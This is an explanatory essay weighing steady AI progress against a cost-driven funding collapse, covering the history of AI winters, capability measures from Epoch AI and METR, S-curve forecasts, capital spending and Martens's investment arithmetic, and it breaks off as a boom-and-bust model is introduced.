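# Steady progress or boom and bust: AI's rising costs and the history of AI winters

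## What the two paths are, and what an AI winter is

Forecasts for artificial intelligence (AI) differ on whether AI systems will keep improving at a regular pace or whether the cost of improving them will exceed what they earn until funding stops. Both outcomes have some precedent. Since about 2012, AI has made one advance after another, and investment has risen steeply. In the decades before that, governments and companies lost faith in the field more than once and moved their money elsewhere.

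On the steady path, AI capabilities keep improving at a regular pace. The usual argument for expecting this is that more computing power and better algorithms will probably keep making models more capable. The policy researcher Leicht (2024) presents this argument and then questions it in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*. Writers often call this path "linear", though progress is a straight line only on some measures.

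On the cost-explosion path, the cost of progress outgrows its returns until funding collapses and an AI winter begins. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it both fall sharply. The economist Storm (2025) is among the bluntest of those who expect this path. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, he argues that the strategy of adding ever more data, chips and dollars "must fail" and that the bubble in data-centre investment "will pop".

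There is also a third view, on which the bubble pops and research carries on regardless. Investors lose a great deal of money, some companies go bankrupt, and the technology keeps improving. The obvious comparison is the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, draws on her own time as an engineer at a telecoms company that went under in it. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, and Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock value, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon bought out would-be rivals and grew. (Onwurah is not relaxed about a repeat. She warns that an AI crash could bring financial and social upheaval.)

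### What the money buys

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers inside a computer program. In a process called training, its developer passes enormous quantities of text, images and other data through the program, adjusting the numbers a little each time. The developer pays for training before the model has earned anything. Running the finished model is a separate cost that grows with each request, but those requests may also bring in income.

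Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Compute requires chips, buildings and electricity. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is called capital expenditure, or capex, and in AI a few companies do most of it. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and equal to 84% of what the four spent in all of 2024. Some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the reason for the surge. As with training, the spending comes before the return, so a company commits money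 to a data centre before it knows whether customers will use all of its capacity.

### Why "linear" misleads

Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on what the vertical axis measures. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, whose points, like exam points, have no natural unit. A time horizon is measured in units of time. It is the length of task a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. The third scale is dollars. The following invented numbers describe the same four years on each scale.

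| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Spending on the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 minutes | $1 billion |
| 2 | 110 | 1 hour | $4 billion |
| 3 | 120 | 2 hours | $16 billion |
| 4 | 130 | 4 hours | $64 billion |

Plotted over time, the index is a straight line that rises ten points a year. The time horizon is an exponential curve that doubles every year, and spending is a steeper one that quadruples. All three are correct plots of the same progress. "Progress is linear" sounds reassuring about the future, although here the first ten points added $3 billion to spending and the last ten added $48 billion. Leicht argued in 2024 that developers of real models likewise have to buy more and more expensive computing power to keep capability rising linearly. TechTarget described the same pressure in 2026 and added that it was not a sign of collapse.

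The rule behind the invented numbers is

index = 100 + 10 × log₄(spending in billions of dollars),

which means that every fourfold increase in spending buys ten points. Year 5 therefore needs $256 billion. If the funders find it, the line stays straight and the field is on the steady path for another year. Suppose instead that they can find only $96 billion. Spending has still gone up by half, and yet the index rises by about three points instead of ten. If spending merely stays at $64 billion, the index doesn't rise at all. Progress on this rule depends on spending continuing to multiply, so trouble starts well before anybody makes a cut. The two paths share years 1 to 4 exactly, and part only when spending can no longer grow as it did.

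A good deal of the disagreement is about two things the rule leaves out. One is that methods improve and chips get cheaper. If, between year 4 and year 5, such gains halved the cost of reaching any given score, 140 points would cost $128 billion, and a flat budget of $64 billion would still add five points. Someone who holds the third view is counting on roughly this.

The index also omits revenue. If revenue quadruples every year, as the bill does, the bill stays the same relative to revenue, and a developer that could afford year 1 can afford year 4. If revenue only doubles every year, as the time horizon does, the bill grows eightfold relative to revenue between year 1 and year 4. The index would be the same in both cases.

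Real training costs have risen even faster than the invented ones. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024), a working paper for the think tank Bruegel that raises the prospect of an "economic winter", Martens puts the cost of training a single frontier model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024. That is a 200,000-fold increase in seven years, or between five- and sixfold a year. This rate can't continue, since six more years of it would bring the cost of one model to about $7 trillion in 2030. Martens projects only that costs could reach billions by then. Growth in training costs therefore has to slow on either path, and the two paths differ on whether progress must slow with it and whether funders would then lose patience.

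### What counts as a winter

The phrase "AI winter", which echoes "nuclear winter", became popular after a panel of AI researchers discussed the danger in 1984. The two winters are usually dated to about 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though some writers extend the second to 2000 or later. Historians also dispute the whole scheme. Thomas Haigh, for example, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first one didn't happen.

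People may call it an AI winter when share prices, investment or research funding falls, or when technical progress stops. Each of these can happen without the others, and a forecast of "the end of the AI boom" may mean any of them.

Share prices move fastest, and they can also recover fastest. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was briefly 20% below its recent high on 25 November 2026. Shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell to just under $75, from a listing price of $83. Six days later they were at $110.76, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), although the chipmaker Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record. The two newspapers link the slide to rising interest rates, circular financing (deals in which suppliers fund their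 own customers), a leadership crisis at Nvidia and doubts about whether the spending will pay off. These are reasons to worry about the investments, but they are not findings about what the models can do.

A fall in investment means that companies order fewer chips and build fewer data centres. Investment and share prices need not fall together, and in late October 2026 they moved in opposite directions. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion of market value in a single day, just after reporting enormous third-quarter capex. (The capex figures predate most of November's slide, so they don't show whether investment held up after it.) A long enough market slump would still reduce construction, because companies that pay for data centres by issuing shares get less money for each share when the price is low. Alphabet,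 Google's parent, was planning to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

Research funding pays for salaries, university grants and compute for experiments. In the 1960s a few government agencies, most of them military, supplied nearly all the money for AI in the United States, so a laboratory could lose its staff if one agency changed its mind. Companies now pay for much of the research as well as the data centres, and they can cut either one first. A company might cancel a data centre and keep its scientists. It might also keep building data centres to serve its customers, but move its scientists from developing new capabilities to making existing ones cheaper. Leicht saw money starting to shift towards cheaper versions of existing capabilities in 2024, when investment was booming.

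A halt in technical progress is different from a loss of funding, because it can happen to a field with plenty of money. Leicht distinguishes plateaus with economic causes, where profits fail to appear and funders scale back, from plateaus with technical causes. A technical plateau could occur if deep learning, the method of training large layered networks that underlies today's models, turned out not to suit some important class of tasks. Research can also progress while funding falls. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh traces the deep learning revival of the 2010s to work that began in the 1980s and continued through the long slump under other names, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

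An AI winter requires a sharp fall in funding and interest that lasts for years, but it doesn't require progress to stop. The price slide of November 2026 does not qualify, and one twice as large would not have qualified either, unless funders and the public had then stayed away for years.

Interest is harder to measure than money. Haigh uses how often a large collection of English texts mentions artificial intelligence, which by 2010 was less than a third as often as at its peak. He takes this decline as the mark of a two-decade winter, but it may not have been worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

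### Where the views part

Which path to expect depends largely on what caused the earlier winters. If funders left because the programs did not work, a field whose products sell may be fairly safe from a repeat. If they left because AI depended on too few sources of money, AI looks less safe today. In the first quarter of 2026, nearly 65% of all venture capital went to four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Waymo and xAI, according to Crunchbase figures cited by TechTarget.

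It also matters whether progress is getting more expensive after accounting for better methods and cheaper chips, which total spending alone doesn't show. If it is, revenue and credit have to cover the extra cost, and people who agree about the technology can disagree completely about how long lenders and shareholders will wait for a return.

Leicht expects any plateau after a loss of funding to be temporary. He argues that computing power would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, because many other industries also want it, and that progress could be explosive once investment returned. On that view, even a real winter would only delay the advances, and the dispute is about how many years the delay would last.

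## The case that AI will keep progressing steadily

People who expect steady progress usually begin with measurements such as the time horizon and an index that pools the results of many tests. Both have risen at a fairly regular rate since 2024. But they also need a reason to expect these trends to continue.

### The measured trends

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single test works as a ruler for several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and neither score separates one model from the next. Epoch AI therefore uses at least four results per model, from a pool of over three dozen benchmarks (standard tests). A statistical model then estimates a capability C for every AI model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, all at once. In outline,

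expected score = σ(a × (C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The parameter *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1 (an invented value). A model with a capability of 140 should score about 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 73%. Because the benchmarks used to test different models overlap, Epoch can put a new model that was tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as an old one.

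Epoch sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to the website Globaia. Earlier scores can move by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Each had the highest score of any model when it came out. The scores run from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the line rises by 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. The steady pace has therefore lasted roughly two and a half years, following a near-doubling in the rate of progress.

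The line has since closely predicted one new model's score. No model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August 2026, which could have looked like a plateau. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 166. The match is partly luck, because the two sources can differ by more than that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 in the data behind the line and 162 in Lee's. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, so the overall line hides some uneven progress.

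METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. It finds out how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, though the model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter.

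METR's equation has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty, so Epoch's index can rise in a straight line while METR's horizon keeps doubling.

| Model | Release | ECI (Epoch AI) | 50% time horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
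| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the last from its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled more than seven times while the index rose by 29 points, or about four points per doubling. The two measures match only loosely from row to row. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on the index, although Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% longer.

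Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the starting year. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since its series began in 2019. In March it corrected its method, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Estimates for individual models are even less certain. Using its original tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from about one hour to four and a half. Using its revised tasks, it got a horizon more than 50% longer for the same model.

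Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This makes the gains up to early 2025 less impressive than they look on METR's chart. It doesn't account for the later gains, because the horizon grew from one hour to about twelve over the following year, well above the range where increases are easier.

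The bigger problem now is that METR is running out of long tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond what the set can measure, and METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at "at least 16 hours". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. Developers' own showcases suggest that models can complete much longer tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5.2 building a working prototype operating system over eight days.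 But companies choose what to showcase, and one success is weak evidence of how often the model would fail.

Both measures also rest on tasks that somebody can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam objects that real work is messier. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models handle much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. OpenAI had launched one of the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra, only on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI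 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Neither result contradicts the trend lines, since a model can improve steadily and still fall short of a good employee. Naam's point about growth is the stronger objection. If it holds up over more than four months, test scores have been rising faster than the usefulness that customers pay for.

### Why the trends might continue

A straight-line trend in past scores does not explain why the trend should continue. The usual explanation is that AI progress has several sources, and when one has slowed, another has taken over. Up to 2024, much of the improvement came from training larger models on more data. Developers then began training models to reason step by step, which also made it possible to improve answers by using more computation at run time.

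Epoch's figures show the handover. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which set the record for models without reasoning training at 137.6. Its own o1, a reasoning model two months older, already stood at 142.7. By then Epoch's two trend lines were about eight points apart, which is more than half a year of progress at the new pace. Without the new method, early 2025 might well have looked like the start of a plateau. (Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so nobody can read from its data how the older approach would have done since.)

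A formal version of this argument comes, oddly enough, from critics of the exponential trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat overall capability as a product of separate technologies. Each follows a sigmoid, or S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, passes an inflection point where growth stops accelerating, and then levels off. In their simplified model,

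f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where x is time, k is the number of technologies and α is the gap between their inflection points. They multiply the technologies because each one makes the others more useful: reasoning achieves little without a good base model, and greatly improves one that is good already.

On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum. A technology well before its inflection point adds about one unit to the growth rate, and one well past it adds almost nothing. With three technologies, the growth rate starts at 3, then falls to about 2, about 1, and finally close to zero. The rate stays constant only if new technologies arrive as quickly as old ones stop contributing. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee that they will continue.

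Progress could stay steady if new methods keep taking over from old ones. This is less reassuring than the straight trend line suggests, because it relies on inventions that nobody has made yet. The record offers some support, but it contains only one clear shift on the scale of the move to reasoning models.

AI research done by AI systems may be the next source of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) describes a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the interval is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that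 the pace has not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how long the effect might last. If the estimate is right, progress at one leading developer is speeding up, and a forecast of steady progress is too cautious.

### The S-curve dispute

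Ge and colleagues also argue that METR's own data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted a single sigmoid:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂).

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling the horizon approaches, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it bends. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. If this fit is right, the gains since the first reasoning model in September 2024 fall on the nearly straight middle of an S-curve, and growth will slow next.

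The sigmoid had a mean squared error of about 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this difference is not decisive. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to make this error small, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so the comparison favours the sigmoid. Because the error is measured in raw time, early models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, have almost no influence, and the last few models determine the curve's shape. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Neither curve was tested on models that hadn't been used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. They call continued exponential growth plausible, and they achieve their stated aim of showing how fragile such forecasts are.

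The single sigmoid does not fit later models, which are a better test of it. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling can hardly be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date on the preprint, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. METR measured this on its revised tasks, which give longer horizons, but scaling it down by the ratio of GPT-5's results on the two sets of tasks still gives nearly eight hours.

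METR's original exponential also underestimated the newer model's horizon. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's revised figure would have brought the horizon to only about six and a half hours by that February.

Ge and colleagues' second version, which uses separate sigmoids for base models and reasoning, is harder to dismiss. The inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so only later results can distinguish the two, and METR's tasks are no longer long enough to do this well. The ECI can help, because it should stop rising if the time horizon stops growing. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about three and a half points above June's record. One model, three months after the supposed inflection point, is weak evidence, but it does count against a plateau that had already begun.

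### A 2023 bet against a winter

None of this shows that funders will keep paying. Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, addressed that question in March 2023 in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a reply to the investor William Eden. Eden expected a winter because he thought AI systems were too unreliable, would soon reach the limits of computer hardware, and would not earn much. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030.

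Grunewald thought the earlier winters had come mainly from a failure to produce impressive results, and current systems were already producing them. He argued that even if transistors stopped shrinking, developers could get more computation through better chip designs, faster connections, more efficient algorithms and more spending. He also thought that critics focused too much on the frontier of what AI can do, where systems are unreliable almost by definition. In one test, an older GPT-3 model had sorted none of 50 ten-number lists correctly. Two years later, Grunewald gave ChatGPT five such lists, and it sorted all five. He added that self-driving cars had disappointed people for years without an obvious collapse in investment.

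Most of Grunewald's predictions have held up, and both capability and spending have kept rising. His prediction about profits was less accurate. He expected products like ChatGPT to be profitable within one or two years, but OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars in 2025.

Another of Grunewald's assumptions, about what investors were betting on, now looks weaker, and this matters more. He believed that they were mostly backing ordinary software tools, not transformative AI (systems that would remake the economy), so a long wait for transformative AI need not scare them off. If investors expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, he wrote, they would be putting in far more than hundreds of millions of dollars at a time. Individual AI companies now raise tens of billions at a time. By his own test, investors have moved towards betting on transformative AI, so slow progress could disappoint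 them in a way that it would not have in 2023.

Under Grunewald's definition, a "winter" today could also leave AI with more money than it had two years ago. At the pace Fitzgerald reports for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would spend about $840 billion in a year. Half of that is $420 billion, still far more than the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Grunewald later agreed that the threshold might be too inclusive, and noted that corporate investment in AI had fallen by 49% between 2014 and 2015, which nobody remembers as a winter. His 5% can't be settled before 2030 in any case.

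### Steady because adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they operate. Even if invention is very fast, adoption cannot be, because it depends on habits, training, law and the redesign of work.

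Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after firms had rebuilt their plants and reorganised their work around many small motors. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. As an example, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

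Trend extrapolation is used to predict next year's scores, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict how fast the economy will change. Their forecast would barely change if next year's scores jumped or stalled. They also doubt that scores measure usefulness. GPT-4 did very well on the bar exam, they point out, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Hong found that the models at the top of the index still fell short of an ordinary employee standard. This is what one would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and it is harder to reconcile with forecasts that infer economic effects directly from the index.

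If this view is right, slow adoption could either lower or raise the risk of an AI winter. If firms are still learning to use the AI systems they already have, demand could keep growing through a pause in new capabilities, and the field would not depend on a breakthrough every year. But companies are paying for data centres now, and on this view much of the income that would justify them is decades away. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still expect funders to lose patience before that income arrives.

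## The case that rising costs will end in a funding collapse

People who expect a funding collapse can accept almost all of the evidence for steady progress, but they doubt that anyone will keep paying for the progress. Their argument has four steps.

1. Each advance in AI costs a multiple of the one before.
2. The returns grow more slowly than the cost.
3. Investors cover the gap, because they expect much larger returns later.
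4. At some point they stop expecting them. Funding falls, and progress, which needed funding to keep growing, falls too.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), its valuation was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Investors who buy at that price are paying mostly for sales they expect Anthropic to make in the future.

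It is harder to show that returns are growing too slowly. The investor Dan Niles points out, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 75% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 48% in the third. Their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion to about $8.4 billion, which he blames on a price war between them. But 48% in three months is still very fast, and losses rose by only about 6%, so they fell by more than a quarter relative to revenue.

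More recent news is worse. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Two flat months at one company don't show that the whole industry's returns are falling behind its costs, though a flat year would be hard to dismiss.

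### From a slowdown to a collapse

Even if all of this is right and spending can't keep multiplying, it could level off rather than collapse. A developer with a flat budget could release new models less often and support itself with income from its existing ones.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, argues in Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst* that heavy investment in a new technology levels off and then falls, as it did with railroads, electricity in the 1920s and the dot-com boom. He expects a repricing and a weaker economy before November 2028. His examples are evidence that investment can fall after a plateau, but they don't explain why it does.

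The companies that supply chips and data centres depend on AI companies continuing to expand their computing capacity. Suppose AI companies own 100 units of capacity and have to replace a fifth of it every year. If they expand to 200 units, they order 100 new units and 20 replacements. If they expand only to 220 the year after, they order 20 new units and 40 replacements. Their total orders fall from 120 units to 60, even though their capacity is still growing.

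Debt makes a fall like this more dangerous, because lenders must be paid on fixed dates. Neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, depend heavily on borrowing. Suppose one earns $3 billion a year, spends $1 billion on running its data centres and owes its lenders $1.8 billion, leaving $200 million. If the rent for its chips falls by 10%, it is $100 million short and has to borrow more, just when lenders have a reason to refuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), considers neoclouds the most vulnerable companies in the industry and warns in Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* that their troubles could spread to Nvidia.

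Fixed costs can also push prices down. Owners pay most of the cost of a data centre before it has any customers. Once it is running, they lose less by accepting any price above the running cost than by leaving it idle, even if that price will never cover the cost of building it. Several owners with spare capacity can undercut one another until none of them recovers its investment. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports Marcus's comparison of the largest cloud companies with an industry known for high expenses, fierce competition and thin margins. Long contracts also create fixed costs. According to the German market report *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly secured about $750 billion of computing capacity, which is 15 times its run rate.

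Companies may see all of this coming and build anyway. Martens calls this the "chicken game factor" in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*. No large technology company wants to be the first to cut its AI investment, and in 2024, when he was writing, investors marked down companies that seemed to be slowing. This race postpones the slowdown and increases what investors stand to lose when it comes.

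Shareholders have since become less keen on the race. Five large companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fear of this spending contributed to the market's trillion-dollar fall in October. If shareholders now reward restraint, companies could slow down before their lenders force them to.

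A supplier that finances its own customers adds another risk. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to a note by the brokerage JM Financial described in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia would have to cover it and would also lose a large buyer of its chips.

So far, though, the industry has coped when one funder pulled back. In February 2026, Nvidia appeared to be cutting a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI to about $20 billion. Marcus (2026) warned in *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent* that the widely expected expansion might not happen at all. But spending kept rising, and the JM Financial note forecasts that capital expenditure at the four largest US cloud companies will grow another 28% in 2027.

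### Martens's arithmetic

In a paper published in October 2024, Martens takes an estimate that the cost of training a leading model grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year between 2016 and 2023, and extends that growth to 2030. At the lower rate, seven years of growth multiplies the cost by about 460. Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $120 million to train in 2023, so its counterpart in 2030 would cost about $55 billion. Martens's own figure is $60 billion. Five more years of the same growth would bring the cost of one model to nearly $6 trillion, which he doesn't consider plausible.

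A developer also needs data centres, which cost about ten times as much as training one model, according to an estimate Martens uses. He extrapolates to a cost of up to $500 billion for each company by 2030. He assumes that at least five companies will still be competing, so their costs would total $2.5 trillion.

Martens describes this total as 7% of world GDP, which appears to be a slip. His own figures for 2030 are about $143 trillion for world GDP and $36 trillion for world investment, so $2.5 trillion is 7% of investment and less than 2% of GDP. By 2035 the same trend would require $250 trillion, which he gives as 160%, and that percentage does use GDP. The trend is still impossible in the long run, as he claims, but the correction makes 2030 look much less alarming. The world could conceivably spend 2% of its GDP on a technology it expected to be very useful.

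Actual spending could even reach $2.5 trillion by 2030 without growing as fast as Martens assumed. Starting from $828 billion in 2026, it would have to rise by about 32% a year, whereas his trend more than doubles every year. (The comparison is rough. His total is the cost of all the infrastructure in place, while the $828 billion is one year's spending and covers more than training.)

Martens then asks how large an economy AI would have to improve in order to pay for itself. Suppose digital companies make up 10% of GDP and invest $1 trillion in AI, and that productivity in the other 90% of the economy rises by 3% as a result. GDP rises by 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%. If the AI companies collect the entire gain, they recover their money in an economy of

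$1 trillion ÷ 0.027 ≈ $37 trillion.

If they collect half of it and their customers keep the rest, the economy has to be twice as large. Martens puts the required size at $72 trillion, although the division comes to $74 trillion. Both figures are close to the combined GDP of the advanced economies, which he puts at $75 trillion, so he calls a $1 trillion investment "a credible choke-point".

This sum allows AI only one year to pay for itself. But a firm that has learned to do the same work in fewer hours saves those hours again the next year. The table shows the GDP needed to recover $1 trillion under different assumptions. The five-year column and the bottom row are additions to Martens's sum. All the figures leave out interest and running costs.

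| Share of the gain that AI companies collect | Repaid in one year | Repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All | $37 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Half | $74 trillion | $15 trillion |
| A tenth | $370 trillion | $74 trillion |

If the investment has five years to pay off and AI companies keep half of the gain, the choke-point disappears, because $15 trillion is only about half the size of the US economy. If competition leaves the companies with a tenth of the gain, the choke-point returns, because five years at a tenth brings in no more than one year at half. A price war could therefore ruin the investment even if AI raised productivity as much as Martens assumes.

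The one-year version has some merit. Martens cites an estimate that AI chips lose their value for training in eight and a half months because better ones appear so quickly. If companies had to spend the trillion again every year just to keep the gain, each year's gain would have to cover that year's spending. But Martens also points out that older chips can still run finished models for customers, so one year is probably too strict.

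He also makes the generous assumption that AI accounts for the entire 3%. He notes that productivity already grows by about 1.5% a year. If his 3% includes growth that would have happened anyway, AI contributes only half of it, and every figure in the table doubles.

The size of the gain is the least certain part. Martens quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.5% over ten years, and economists at Goldman Sachs, who expect nearly 10%. In economies worth $75 trillion, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than $400 billion a year by the end of the decade, and Goldman Sachs's implies roughly $7 trillion. Whether a trillion-dollar investment looks reckless or cheap therefore depends on which estimate is used.

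Martens thinks an AI winter is possible and runaway growth less likely, but he expects something less dramatic than either. Better hardware, software and model designs might make improvement cheaper, or a different kind of model might replace the present one. In December 2024 he still described investment costs as a chokepoint even in the most optimistic scenarios, according to Markus' Academy's *The Incongruent Economics of AI*.

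Three months after that talk, he published *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), a Bruegel policy brief named after a Chinese developer of low-cost models. It reports that larger training runs had begun to bring diminishing returns by mid-2024. Developers were moving from costly pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, to cheaper fine-tuning and longer reasoning. If so, his $60 billion figure extrapolated a cost that developers were already trying to avoid.

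Martens also warns in the brief that developers can extract knowledge from one another's models, and that this free-riding makes it harder for them to protect their investments. Copying makes progress cheaper for the field as a whole, but leaves a smaller share of the gain for whoever paid for the original model.

### A model of boom and bust

Martens's sums don't describe how a boom would turn into a bust. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, propose a mathematical model in which a market can do this on its own, without a financial shock or a technical failure. It follows the supply x of a product, the demand y for it and the investment z in producing it:

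x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u₀) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz

The mark ′ means "rate of change over time".

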